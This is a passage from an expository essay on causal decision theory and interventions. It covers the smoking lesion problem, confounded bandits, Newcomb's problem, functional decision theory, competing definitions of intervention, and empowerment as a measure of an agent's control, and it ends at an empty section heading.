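P(cancer | not smoke) ≈ 0.097 × 0.5 + 0.903 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09.

If somebody sets the smoking from outside, the share of people with the lesion stays at 30%, so

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185,

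and P(cancer | do(not smoke)) is the same sum.

Suppose smoking adds 1 unit of utility for someone and cancer subtracts 100. With the conditional probabilities, smoking has an expected utility of about −32 and abstaining about −9, so this person should abstain. With the interventional probabilities, smoking has an expected utility of −17.5 and abstaining −18.5, so they should smoke. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the advice to abstain irrational because it neglects what the agent knows about causes. Evidential theorists have mostly tried to show that their theory doesn't give that advice.

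### What an inclination reveals

The "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells put forward in 1982, assumes that the lesion influences smoking through an urge that the agent can feel. Suppose that everybody with the lesion feels the urge and nobody else does. Somebody who feels it can infer that they have the lesion, and their probability of cancer is 0.5 whether or not they smoke. For somebody who doesn't feel it, the probability is 0.05 either way. Once the agent has taken the urge into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so evidential decision theory also recommends smoking.

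In the graph, the urge lies on the back-door path between smoking and cancer, and conditioning on it blocks the path. Vassend observes that sophisticated evidential theorists are in effect imitating causal reasoning when they look for the right variables to condition on. He adds that if each side may justify its probabilities however it likes, the theories no longer differ.

Causal theorists need the urge too. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* imagines a gene that makes people smoke and also makes smoking cause cancer. Susan, who would mildly prefer to smoke, must decide whether to. Suppose that 1% of people carry the gene, that 95% of carriers and 0.1% of others smoke, and that smoking gives cancer to every carrier and to nobody else. About 91% of smokers then get cancer, but P(cancer | do(smoke)) is only 1%. If cancer is 50 times as bad for Susan as smoking is pleasant, an intervention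 that makes a randomly chosen person smoke looks worthwhile, and smoking looks like a good idea.

If carriers smoke because they want to, the example is a weaker objection to causal decision theory than intended, because a causal theorist can give Susan better advice. Nearly everybody who wants to smoke is then a carrier, so Susan should raise her probability of having the gene before she compares her options. The 1% figure, though correct for a stranger, is too low for her. An intervention doesn't change the probabilities of things it doesn't affect, but those probabilities must already reflect everything the agent knows, including its own inclinations.

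### A casino that exploits inclinations

An agent can lose a great deal by ignoring its inclinations, as Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, showed in 2015. They imagine a casino with two slot machines. Which one a gambler goes for depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, each of which has probability 1/2. Sober gamblers go for machine 1 when the lights are steady and machine 2 when they blink, and drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers don't know this about themselves, but the casino does, and its machines can detect drunkenness. It sets the probability of a win as follows:

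| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Win rate on that machine | Win rate on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | steady | machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| sober | blinking | machine 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| drunk | steady | machine 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four rows are equally common, so gamblers who play the machine that attracts them win 15% of the time, but the law requires 30%. State inspectors test the casino by recruiting gamblers and paying them to play a machine picked at random. Half get the machine they would have chosen and half get the other. Overall, 30% win, so the casino passes.

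Neither set of figures gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine, because each machine pays out 0.15 of the time for people who choose it and 0.30 of the time for people the inspectors send to it. But a gambler who notices which machine they are drawn to and plays the other one wins (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45 of the time. The paper doesn't print this last figure, but it follows from the payouts.

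It also follows from the two averages, without the table. Half of the people the inspectors send to machine 1 were drawn to it anyway, and they win at a rate of 0.15. If the other half win at rate q, then 0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × q, so q = 0.45. Someone with both the observational and the experimental data can therefore calculate q, which neither dataset determines alone.

Bareinboim and colleagues call their rule the regret decision criterion. It tells the agent to choose the machine a that maximises

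E(Y_a | X = x),

where x is the machine the agent was about to play and Y_a is what the agent would win on machine a. When a differs from x, this is a counterfactual quantity, since it concerns how people who were about to play one machine would have done on the other. Gamblers can still estimate it by experiment. They stop just before playing, note which machine they were going to play, and then let a coin decide.

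The gambler's inclination and final choice are two events with different causes. Drunkenness and the lights produce the inclination, so it is evidence about them. The final choice comes from a coin or from a rule that the gambler applies to the inclination, so it adds no information about drunkenness or the lights once the gambler has noted the inclination. The gambler should therefore condition on the inclination and treat the choice as an intervention, using P(win | do(a), inclination = x).

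Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored the inclination, ended about 150 wins short of the best possible play. Choosing at random would fall equally short, since 1,000 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 150. When the algorithm treated the inclination as one more observed variable, the shortfall dropped to about 11. A third version also started with the win rates of ordinary gamblers and, early on, favoured whichever machine looked better. It fell short by about 1. Most of the improvement therefore came from observing the inclination, which an agent can do without counterfactual notation. Bareinboim and colleagues caution, however, that not every observable variable is safe to adjust for.

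The same result can occur when the machines aren't tied. In a second set-up, machine 1 has the higher win rate among people who choose for themselves (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 has a slightly higher win rate under random assignment (0.375 against 0.35). Gamblers drawn to machine 1 would have a win rate of 0.60 on machine 2, compared with 0.40 on machine 1. Those drawn to machine 2 would have a win rate of 0.30 on machine 1, compared with 0.15 on machine 2. Both groups should therefore again choose the machine they aren't drawn to.

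### Newcomb's problem

The casino can't respond to a gambler's decision to switch. A more capable opponent might predict the final choice, including whether the gambler would go against an inclination. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, involves such an opponent.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box. Suppose that she is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Conditioning on the choice gives

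one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

If the choice is an intervention, it does not change the probability p that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

Evidential theorists favour taking one box because people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, calls it uncontroversial that you should *expect* to be better off if you one-box, and close to a truism that you should choose the option you expect to leave you better off. With these sums, conditioning favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

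The causal theorist replies that the money is already in the box or it isn't. Taking one box is good evidence of being rich but, in terms Stern borrows from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, an ineffective strategy for getting rich. Some causal theorists add that the problem merely rewards irrational people. Stern, who has causal sympathies, thinks they need a better explanation of why anyone should depart from the truism.

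Attending to one's inclinations helps if the predictor relied only on them, because an agent who has already noticed an inclination to one-box learns nothing more about the prediction by acting on it. But Stern points out that the predictor may also have considered whether the agent would follow through. The choice is then correlated with the contents of the box even given everything the agent knows. By the last section's criterion, the choice is not an intervention, because something hidden influenced both the choice and the outcome.

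### Whether a genuine choice has to be an intervention

An agent's free choice is not enough to make an action an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and then, of their own free will, sets a barometer to match. The barometer reading still correlates with storms.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises a more fundamental difficulty. Suppose an agent's make-up fully determines which boxes it takes, and the predictor sometimes errs only because she has an imperfect view of that make-up. The choice then has no independent source of variation, so no event could count as the intervention. Yet the agent still has a decision to make, as do robots, which Schwarz mentions because few people credit them with an uncaused will. Independent variation can also be of the wrong kind. Random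 electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles might occasionally make its hand go to one box. These are interventions in the technical sense, but an option shouldn't be evaluated by supposing that one occurs, because the agent has no control over them.

These objections count against Glymour and Meek's approach, which treats an intervention as an event to condition on. Pearl's do(x) requires no such event, since it replaces an equation in the model whether or not anything in the world could override the agent's make-up. But the notation doesn't show why an agent that knows its choice has causes should reason from the altered model.

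The interventionist can concede that the agent in Newcomb's problem is probably not intervening. Stern sets out a reply on which a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should therefore set aside the likely possibility that its choice isn't genuine, and choose as if it were. This preserves the advice to take both boxes, but tailors it to a situation that the agent believes it isn't in. Huber faces a similar problem. He counts causal decision theory as a species of evidential decision theory in which agents condition on their total evidence, and says that this evidence often includes the information that the agent brings the act about all by herself. But the agent in Newcomb's problem has good reason to doubt that she does.

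Granting step 2 doesn't quite establish step 4 either. The causal Markov condition is about objective chances, and an agent may be unsure what those chances are. Stern imagines two forecasters, one of whom is right. The first puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai both at 0.8, and the second puts both at 0.4. Neither event affects the other, and each forecaster treats them as independent. But someone who trusts the two forecasters equally and then sees rain in New Orleans should trust the first one more, and so raise their probability of bad air in Shanghai from 0.6 to about 0.67.

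An agent's own choice can be evidence in the same way. In an example Schwarz works through, the agent has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer under one hypothesis, and both chances are 0.1 under another. The agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Intervening to smoke raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and so raises the probability of cancer from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although smoking has no effect on cancer under either hypothesis.

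Stern proposes to repair the argument by adding conditions that a genuine choice must meet. Under "chance transparency", the agent must be certain how likely it is to choose each option. The chance of each option is then the same under every hypothesis the agent considers, so its choice is not evidence for one hypothesis over another, and the probability of cancer in Schwarz's example stays at 0.5. A more demanding condition, "chance indifference", requires the options to be equally likely. Stern admits that this may seem too strict, since upbringing and personality incline people one way or another.

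Stern applies the stricter condition to cases of foreknowledge. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, and the only possible causes are smoking and a genetic condition that is much more dangerous to the baby and has a probability of 10%. If she smokes, the probability of the condition stays at 10%, but if she doesn't, the condition must be responsible. This holds even if her choice is a perfect intervention, because she has conditioned on the baby's low weight, which both the choice and the condition affect. Causal theorists think it would be absurd for her to take up smoking, since it can't change the baby's genes. Stern gets their answer by treating the low weight as if somebody had set it from outside, which breaks the connection between smoking and the condition. Chance indifference is supposed to justify this, because the oracle's news would otherwise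 make the two options unequally likely. He accepts that anyone who finds these conditions excessive may have the start of an argument against the causal theorist's recommendations.

A different repair, which Schwarz credits to Stern's earlier work, weighs each causal hypothesis K by how probable it was before the agent chose:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_y P(y | do(a), K) U(y).

Schwarz argues that the do() is now redundant because the choice can no longer shift the weights on the hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Under either hypothesis, ordinary conditioning makes taking both boxes worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms had proposed theories of this form, without Pearl's operator, by the early 1980s.

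Schwarz seems right that the agent doesn't need a special event of intervening, or a choice without causes. But his formula has the same form as back-door adjustment, and with the lesion as K it gives 0.185 again. The formula gives the causal theorist's answers only if the hypotheses describe things the act doesn't affect, so the agent still has to know what its act affects. The causal theorist can therefore give up step 2 and hold the weights fixed because the choice doesn't influence what they are about. An evidential theorist will ask why influence should matter when the correlation is so strong. The four-step argument was supposed to settle that question from premises both sides could accept, and without step 2 it no longer does.

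### Setting the output of the decision procedure

So far, the agent has either conditioned on its act or set it. It might also set a cause of the act. *Decision theory*, a post about how agents should represent their own options, contrasts two kinds of agent. The first considers each possible state of a node for its action, and it takes both boxes because the contents of the opaque box don't depend on that node. The second also models the physical circuitry between its senses and its outputs. If it evaluates its options by setting that circuitry, and the predictor made her prediction by inspecting the circuitry, the contents of the box may change with the choice.

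In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, the agent sets the output of its decision procedure. The theory treats this procedure as a mathematical function from a description of the problem to a choice, and the same function can be computed in more than one place. If the predictor made her forecast by working out what the function returns, its output affects both the forecast and the act. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, setting the output to "one box" yields an expected $990,000 and "both boxes" yields $11,000, the same figures that evidential decision theory gives.

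The smoking lesion problem distinguishes the two theories. The lesion doesn't depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns, so setting the procedure's output leaves the probability of the lesion at 30% and the probability of cancer at 18.5%.

| What the agent does with its choice | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act | one box | abstain, unless it has taken an urge into account |
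| Sets the act | both boxes | smoke |
| Sets the output of its procedure | one box | smoke |

The combination in the last row appeals to people who think that one should leave with the million but that giving up a harmless pleasure is pointless. It depends on a kind of causal model that nobody has fully worked out. Mathematics determines which output a deterministic function returns for a given problem. Supposing that it returns the other output means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and it isn't clear what else one should then hold fixed. The equations in Pearl's models specify what would happen in cases that never arise, but there is no agreed way to write such equations for the output of a function.

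Functional decision theory's advice also depends on how the predictor works. Suppose she gives people a personality test, and the traits it measures go with one-boxing in 99% of cases. Her method doesn't involve working out the agent's decision, so her prediction doesn't depend on the output of the agent's procedure, and the theory recommends taking both boxes. Her record could be identical to that of a predictor who simulates people's reasoning, so an agent that knew only the record couldn't tell which graph was correct. It would need to know something about her method before it could apply the theory.

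Most decisions involve no predictor and no copy of the agent. In these cases, the output of the agent's decision procedure affects the world only through the act, so it makes no difference whether the agent sets the output or the act.

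## What an actuator can set, and how much follows from it

An agent directly controls very little, whether it sets its act or the output of its decision procedure. A heating controller can switch a heater on but can't directly set the temperature of the room, and a robot can send currents to the motors in its arm but can't directly set the position of a cup. Before we describe an agent's action as do(temperature = 20), we need to know what the agent would have to do for that description to be accurate.

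### From a command to a variable further out

Suppose running a heater for an hour warms a room by 4 degrees. A room that starts at 12 degrees reaches 16, and one that starts at 15 reaches 19. The command "on" fixes the heater's state, but the room's final temperature still depends on its starting temperature. The command is therefore only a soft intervention on the temperature.

A routine with feedback can produce the same result from different starting points. If the controller keeps the heater on until the thermometer shows 20, the room ends at 20 from either starting temperature, though the heater runs for two hours in the colder room and an hour and a quarter in the warmer one. The choice to run the routine, rather than any single command within it, works as an intervention on the temperature. Similarly, a fixed sequence of motor currents moves a cup to a place that depends on where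 the cup was, but a routine that finds the cup, grasps it and puts it on a mark works from many starting positions within the robot's reach.

An animal's movements also affect distant variables through a chain of steps. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, discuss an experiment in which rats learned that a light brings both a noise and food. The experimenters then gave them a lever that produced the noise. The rats searched for food less eagerly after pressing the lever than when they heard the noise without pressing it. We would expect this if the rats treated the press as an intervention on the noise, since a noise they made themselves was no evidence of the light. Torresan and Baltieri consider the result suggestive but not conclusive, and add that there is no settled way to tell from behaviour whether an animal is intervening.

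### Two definitions of an intervention

Pearl's do(X = x) replaces an equation but doesn't specify what event could bring this about. James Woodward, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation and manipulability, developed an alternative that describes the event itself. An event I is an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y if it meets four conditions:

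- M1: I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- M2: I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves every cause of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The heating routine meets M1 if it gets the room to 20 whatever the weather. But if the controller runs it only on freezing nights, and Y is whether the pipes in the attic burst, the routine violates M3, because the cold both starts the routine and bursts the pipes. Someone who ignored this might conclude that heating the bedroom makes pipes burst. A placebo effect violates M2, because being given even a useless drug by a doctor speeds recovery by a route that bypasses the drug's chemistry.

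Pearl's definition of an intervention requires all the other mechanisms to stay intact, including any mechanism by which X affects Y. This causes no problem when calculating with a finished model, but it looks circular as an account of what it is for X to cause Y, because we would need to know about that mechanism to know whether an intervention had taken place. Woodward's conditions concern routes to Y that bypass X, not the effect of X on Y, so an experimenter can check them before knowing whether X has any effect on Y.

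Pearl and Woodward also differ over interventions that nobody could carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, and in Pearl's framework one can set the moon's pull to another value and calculate the result. Woodward's conditions may be physically impossible to meet here, because anything massive enough to shift the moon might also pull on the sea, which would violate M2. He still accepts that the moon causes the tides, because Newton's theory determines what would happen if somebody could move the moon without disturbing anything else. On both accounts, then, do(x) can be meaningful even when no agent has an actuator that can set X.

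### When an action moves several variables

Suppose the controller can also cool the bedroom by opening a window until the thermometer shows 15. This lets in street noise. Somebody asleep in the room wakes on 10% of quiet nights and 40% of noisy ones, whatever the temperature. Opening the window then raises the probability of waking from 10% to 40%, although the cold has no effect on it.

In Pearl's terms, the controller has replaced two equations. Its action is do(temperature = 15, noise = loud), and P(wake | do(temperature = 15)) on an otherwise quiet night is still 10%. In Woodward's terms, opening the window is not an intervention on temperature with respect to waking, because it also affects waking through noise. It may well be an intervention on temperature with respect to whether the butter on the bedside table hardens, since noise doesn't affect butter. The two definitions are consistent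 about what happened, but Woodward's is more practical because one only has to consider side effects that could influence the outcome of interest. A description in Pearl's notation has to include every variable in the model whose equation the action changed.

If the model has no variable for noise, somebody using Pearl's notation may record the action as do(temperature = 15) and conclude that cold wakes people. Woodward's conditions cover all existing causal routes, including those missing from the model, so the action still violates M2. But a person who hasn't thought of noise won't notice the violation, so even with a better definition, people still need to know what their actions disturb.

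### Total cholesterol

Some variables can't change without a change in their components, and the effect then depends on which components change. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed the standard example in 2004. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which in the example protects against it. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, put numbers on this. Measured as deviations from the average, LDL and HDL are independent and vary equally, and the severity of heart disease is

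D = 2 × LDL − HDL + a random term.

Raising the total by 1 can then have quite different effects:

| How the total rises by 1 | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Expected change in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| through LDL alone | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| through HDL alone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| half through each | ½ | ½ | +½ |

In data collected without intervention, people whose total cholesterol is 1 higher have a heart disease value, D, that is ½ higher on average, because on average half of the excess is LDL. A model with just two variables and an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease would therefore predict that any intervention raising the total by 1 raises D by ½ on average.

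Pearl's operation gives a clear answer in the two-variable model, but the answer is right only if LDL and HDL happen to rise together. If we add LDL and HDL to the model, the equation for total cholesterol is a definition, not a mechanism. Nobody can replace it with a constant and leave LDL and HDL unchanged, because the three numbers would no longer add up.

Woodward's conditions don't settle the matter either. If LDL counts as a cause of heart disease separate from total cholesterol, then a drug that raises LDL acts by a route that bypasses the total. So does anything else that changes the total, which makes an intervention on total cholesterol impossible. If LDL counts as part of the total, there is no bypass, and all three manipulations in the table qualify as interventions, with three different effects. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect until someone specifies how to raise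 it. An agent can avoid this problem because it has no actuator for total cholesterol. It can prescribe a particular drug or diet, each of which has a definite effect on a given patient.

### Can one mechanism change without the others?

Pearl's definition assumes that we can change one mechanism in a system without changing the others. Philosophers call this property modularity. Nancy Cartwright argued against it in two papers, including "Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail" (2001). She objected that the parts of real systems often serve several causal relations at once. Suppose one fan carries warm air from a burner to a bedroom and a study. One equation describes how the bedroom's temperature depends on the burner, and another describes how the study's does, but the fan's speed enters both, so changing it changes both equations.

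Cartwright also criticized interventionist accounts as "operationalist", because they seem to confuse one test for causation with causation itself. She thought this led them to deny that something is a cause merely because nobody can apply the test. She called them "monolithic" because they rank usefulness for manipulation above every other sign of causation, such as contact or the transfer of energy.

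Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that interventionists make claims about what would happen under an intervention. Such claims can be true even when nobody can intervene, and purely observational data can support them. He accepts that his account relies on a single criterion, but he asks for a realistic case in which another criterion clearly leads to a better verdict, and he thinks Cartwright hasn't provided an uncontroversial one. A criterion that required energy transfer, for example, would not count a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death, because no energy passes from the gardener to the plant, yet most people would call the failure a cause.

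This is a good defence of the meaning of causal claims. In the fan example, we can imagine somebody blocking the vent to the study, and the claim that the bedroom would then stay warm is either true or false. But the defence is much less helpful to a controller that operates only the burner and the fan. The controller can't warm the bedroom without warming the study, even if it is clear what would happen if it could. When mechanisms share parts, the causal facts may stay the same, but an agent can exploit fewer of them separately.

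### Actions as transformations of a state

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, starts from actions, whereas the analysis above starts from a list of variables and identifies which actions set them. He considers a robot that has to learn about its surroundings by acting, without being told what the variables are or what counts as an intervention on them. He thinks treating each motor command as an intervention yields little of interest.

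Let X be the set of possible states of the whole situation, including the agent's memory. If the agent runs a routine a from a given state, it ends up in some other state. The routine therefore defines a function from states to states, which Cohen writes do_X(a): X → X. Some process then runs its course without interference and leads to an outcome in a set Y. So the outcome of a routine is also a function of the starting state x:

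outcome_a(x) = proc(do_X(a)(x)),

where proc is the function for the process. Cohen's example is a robot arm with a camera and a set of dominoes. The robot can place a domino, remove one, put up a barrier, or choose which domino to push. The process consists of pushing the chosen domino and waiting for everything to stop moving.

We get variables by dividing the outcome into parts, such as the end state of each domino. After a given routine, one variable "determines" another if a single function gives the second's value from the first's for every starting state. This is too weak to count as causation, because if the robot sets up the dominoes in exactly the same way every time, the end state of each domino determines that of every other.

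Cohen therefore requires that a mechanism still hold after further actions. In a row of three dominoes, the third falls if the first does, but not after the robot removes the second. The third also falls if the second does, and this remains true when the robot removes the first or puts a barrier in front of it, so the relation between the second and the third qualifies as a mechanism. This relation has exceptions too, because a barrier between those two dominoes would break it, as would pushing the row from the other end, but Cohen counts such actions as changing the mechanism.

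Given a set of mechanisms, an action behaves like a "surgical" intervention if it invalidates exactly one of them and replaces it with one that still holds under other actions. Placing a barrier between the second and third dominoes meets this condition, because the third domino then stays up even if the second falls, and the first still knocks over the second. If the arm nudges the first domino out of line while placing the barrier, the action breaks two mechanisms and fails the condition. Cohen calls an action "effective" if it gives a variable the same final value from every starting state, as the heating routine does for temperature.

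In the dominoes example, interventions on different mechanisms also give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable overwrites an earlier one. The first property seems useful to a robot, because it can try two routines meant for different mechanisms in both orders. If the results differ, at least one routine probably disturbs more than its target.

Cohen also gives a condition for a simplified model to be accurate. Carrying out an action and then describing the result in the model's terms must give the same answer as describing the starting state and then applying the model's version of the action. The same must hold for the process. A model that describes a patient only by total cholesterol fails this test, because two people with the same total can go on to have different degrees of heart disease. The drug and the diet are still unambiguous, since each is a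 definite function on the full state of the body. Cohen concedes that defining interventions this way is impractical for most of science, where nobody can write down the full state.

The account is a sketch that assumes for convenience, among other things, that every action is always available and that the agent never acts during the process. The condition for a clean intervention also depends on a set of mechanisms. No relation between variables holds under every possible action, so someone has to decide which actions a relation must hold under to count as a mechanism. Cohen also leaves open whether a model should include actions that no routine could carry out, such as removing the moon.

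### Matching actions to interventions by their results

Jørgensen and colleagues show that a causal model can become impossible to refute if we presume that an action was an intervention on X because its results look like those of do(X = x). This inference is tempting because it is often hard to know what an action disturbs.

They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar does something that puts B at 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he intervened on A as well, so his action doesn't count. He tries again, and this time the distribution of A is unchanged. Sofia takes this as proof that she was right. But she would have rejected any action that changed the distribution of A, so her prediction couldn't have failed even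 if B caused A.

Sofia's replies rely on the reasonable-sounding rule that an action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it changes them in the intended way, doesn't change how any other variable depends on its parents, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention. So every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every experiment. If a drug raises total cholesterol by 1 and heart disease rises by 2 instead of the predicted ½, a defender of the two-variable model can say that the drug also intervened on heart disease.

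It isn't easy to find a better rule. Jørgensen and colleagues list four properties that one might want:

- An action whose results match those of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
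- An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention at all.

They prove that any rule with all four properties is equivalent to Sofia's, so at least one property must be given up. A rule can give up the first by recognising only hard interventions. The drug then has to count as a hard intervention on total cholesterol, since it shifts the total by 1 and heart disease still varies with the total. The two-variable model predicts the wrong result, and the experiment refutes it. A rule that gives up the second property, and in effect presumes that each action has a single target, also allows refutation. But under that rule, one clumsy action that moves two variables is enough to refute an otherwise sensible model. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a set of coordinated actions under which the model with the correct arrow fails and a model with the arrow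 reversed passes.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that achieves the intended change. If we want to know what smoking does to the heart, we should discount participants who take up smoking and a strict exercise regime together. But it is hard to say which action is simplest. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine somebody who can go to any of six positions, 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward, and position 2 is the closest of those on the left. Somebody who picks positions at random gets the reward two thirds of the time on the left, and a model with only the variables "side" and "reward" predicts the same rate for going left. If the simplest way of going left is the least specific one, picking any of the three left-hand positions at random, the model is right. If it is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person always goes to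 position 2 and never gets the reward.

An agent can partly avoid this circularity by classifying its actions before it sees their results. It knows which command it issued or which routine it started, and can record every trial under that label. The trials can then refute the hypothesis that "this routine sets the temperature and doesn't affect anything else that matters to the sleeper". The circularity returns if the agent discards the trials in which something else changed, on the grounds that it hadn't performed the routine properly.

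### The outcomes within an agent's reach

Suppose that an agent knows what its outputs do. The next question is how much it can bring about. Let A be the agent's output and Y the outcome. By holding its output at one setting or another, the agent can reach the outcome distributions in the set

R_fixed = { P(y | do(a)) : a is an available setting }.

If the agent can observe something, o, before it acts, it can also follow a policy π, which gives each setting a probability π(a | o) that depends on the observation. The distribution of outcomes is then

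P(y | do(π)) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_a π(a | o) P(y | do(a), o),

and R_policy is the set of all the distributions that the agent can obtain from its available policies. A fixed setting is a policy that ignores the observation, so R_policy includes everything in R_fixed and often much more.

The boxes with the prize and the frog show how large the difference can be. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is finds it with probability 1/2, whichever box it opens, so R_fixed contains only one distribution of prizes and frogs. If the agent can look into the boxes first, it can find the prize every time, never, or with any probability in between. The agent has the same actuator in both cases, and only its access to information differs.

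These sets completely describe what the agent can do to Y, but they don't measure how much it can do. If one agent's set contains another's, the first agent can clearly do more, but if neither contains the other, we need a further measure to compare them.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure meant to quantify an agent's options without reference to any particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. The inventors of the measure hoped that it would give artificial agents something sensible to do when they have no set task, and that it might explain some animal behaviour. Salge and colleagues say the evidence for these hypotheses is not yet conclusive.

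The definition comes from information theory. The mutual information of two variables is the average number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that an agent could create between its output A and a later reading S of its own sensors, by choosing how often to use each setting:

E = max over p(a) of Σ_a p(a) Σ_s P(s | do(a)) log₂ [ P(s | do(a)) / P(s) ],

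where P(s) = Σ_a p(a) P(s | do(a)) is the overall probability of a reading. Engineers call such a maximum the capacity of a channel, and here the channel runs from the agent's actuators through the world to its sensors. Papers on the subject usually write P(s | a) instead of P(s | do(a)), but *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) makes explicit the assumption that the agent is free to choose p(a) without constraints. A freely chosen output has no common cause with the reading, so the probabilities have to be the interventional ones.

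If each output always leads to a different reading, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outputs, so a reliable two-way switch gives 1 bit and four distinguishable outputs give 2. In noisy cases, it still roughly measures how many settings the agent could tell apart by their effects. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) interprets it this way and treats it as a generalisation of controllability, the control engineering term for being able to steer a system into any state. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same next state.

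Now take a lamp with a faulty switch. One time in four, the lamp ends up in the opposite state to the one the agent chose. By symmetry, the best the agent can do is to choose "on" and "off" equally often. The lamp is then on half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Once we know what the agent chose, the remaining uncertainty is

¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.5 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits.

The agent's empowerment is the difference, about 0.19 bits. A switch that works three times out of four gives less than a fifth of the control of a perfect one. Empowerment also depends on how the switch fails. If it always succeeds in turning the lamp off and fails only when turning it on, again one time in four, empowerment is about 0.56 bits.

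The second case is a display that copies the weather. Sun and rain are equally likely, the display shows whichever it is, and a sensor reads the weather later the same day, before it has changed. The display matches the reading every time, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information, even though the display has no effect on the weather. If somebody sets the display to "sun" or to "rain", the probability of a sunny reading is still 1/2. P(s | do(a)) then equals P(s) for every setting, so every logarithm in the formula is zero, and so is the empowerment.

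An agent that always leaves its lamp off shares no information with the lamp, because neither ever varies. If the switch is reliable, though, the agent's empowerment is still 1 bit. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment measures what an agent could send through the channel, not what it does send. A record of an agent's behaviour therefore isn't enough to determine its empowerment.

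### Empowerment with feedback

An agent that doesn't know when the faulty switch will fail has an empowerment of 0.19 bits. Suppose the switch fails because its wiring is reversed on a quarter of days. An agent that knows whether the wiring is reversed today can put the lamp in either state, so its empowerment given that knowledge is 1 bit. One version of the measure averages the effects of each setting over all possible states of the world before calculating the capacity, which gives 0.19 bits again.

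The agent could also discover the state of the wiring by trying the switch. The usual definition for several steps measures the capacity from a fixed sequence of n actions to a sensor reading at the end. With two uses of the switch, this capacity is still only 0.19 bits, because the lamp's final state depends on the last setting and on the wiring, which a fixed sequence can't adjust to. An agent that tries the switch, looks at the lamp and corrects the setting if necessary can leave the lamp either on or off. If we treat the choice between these two policies as the agent's output, the capacity is 1 bit.

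*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of empowerment in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. This version takes in the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. Its value is never lower than under the original definition, and over T steps it is at most T times the logarithm of the number of available actions.

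### What the number leaves out

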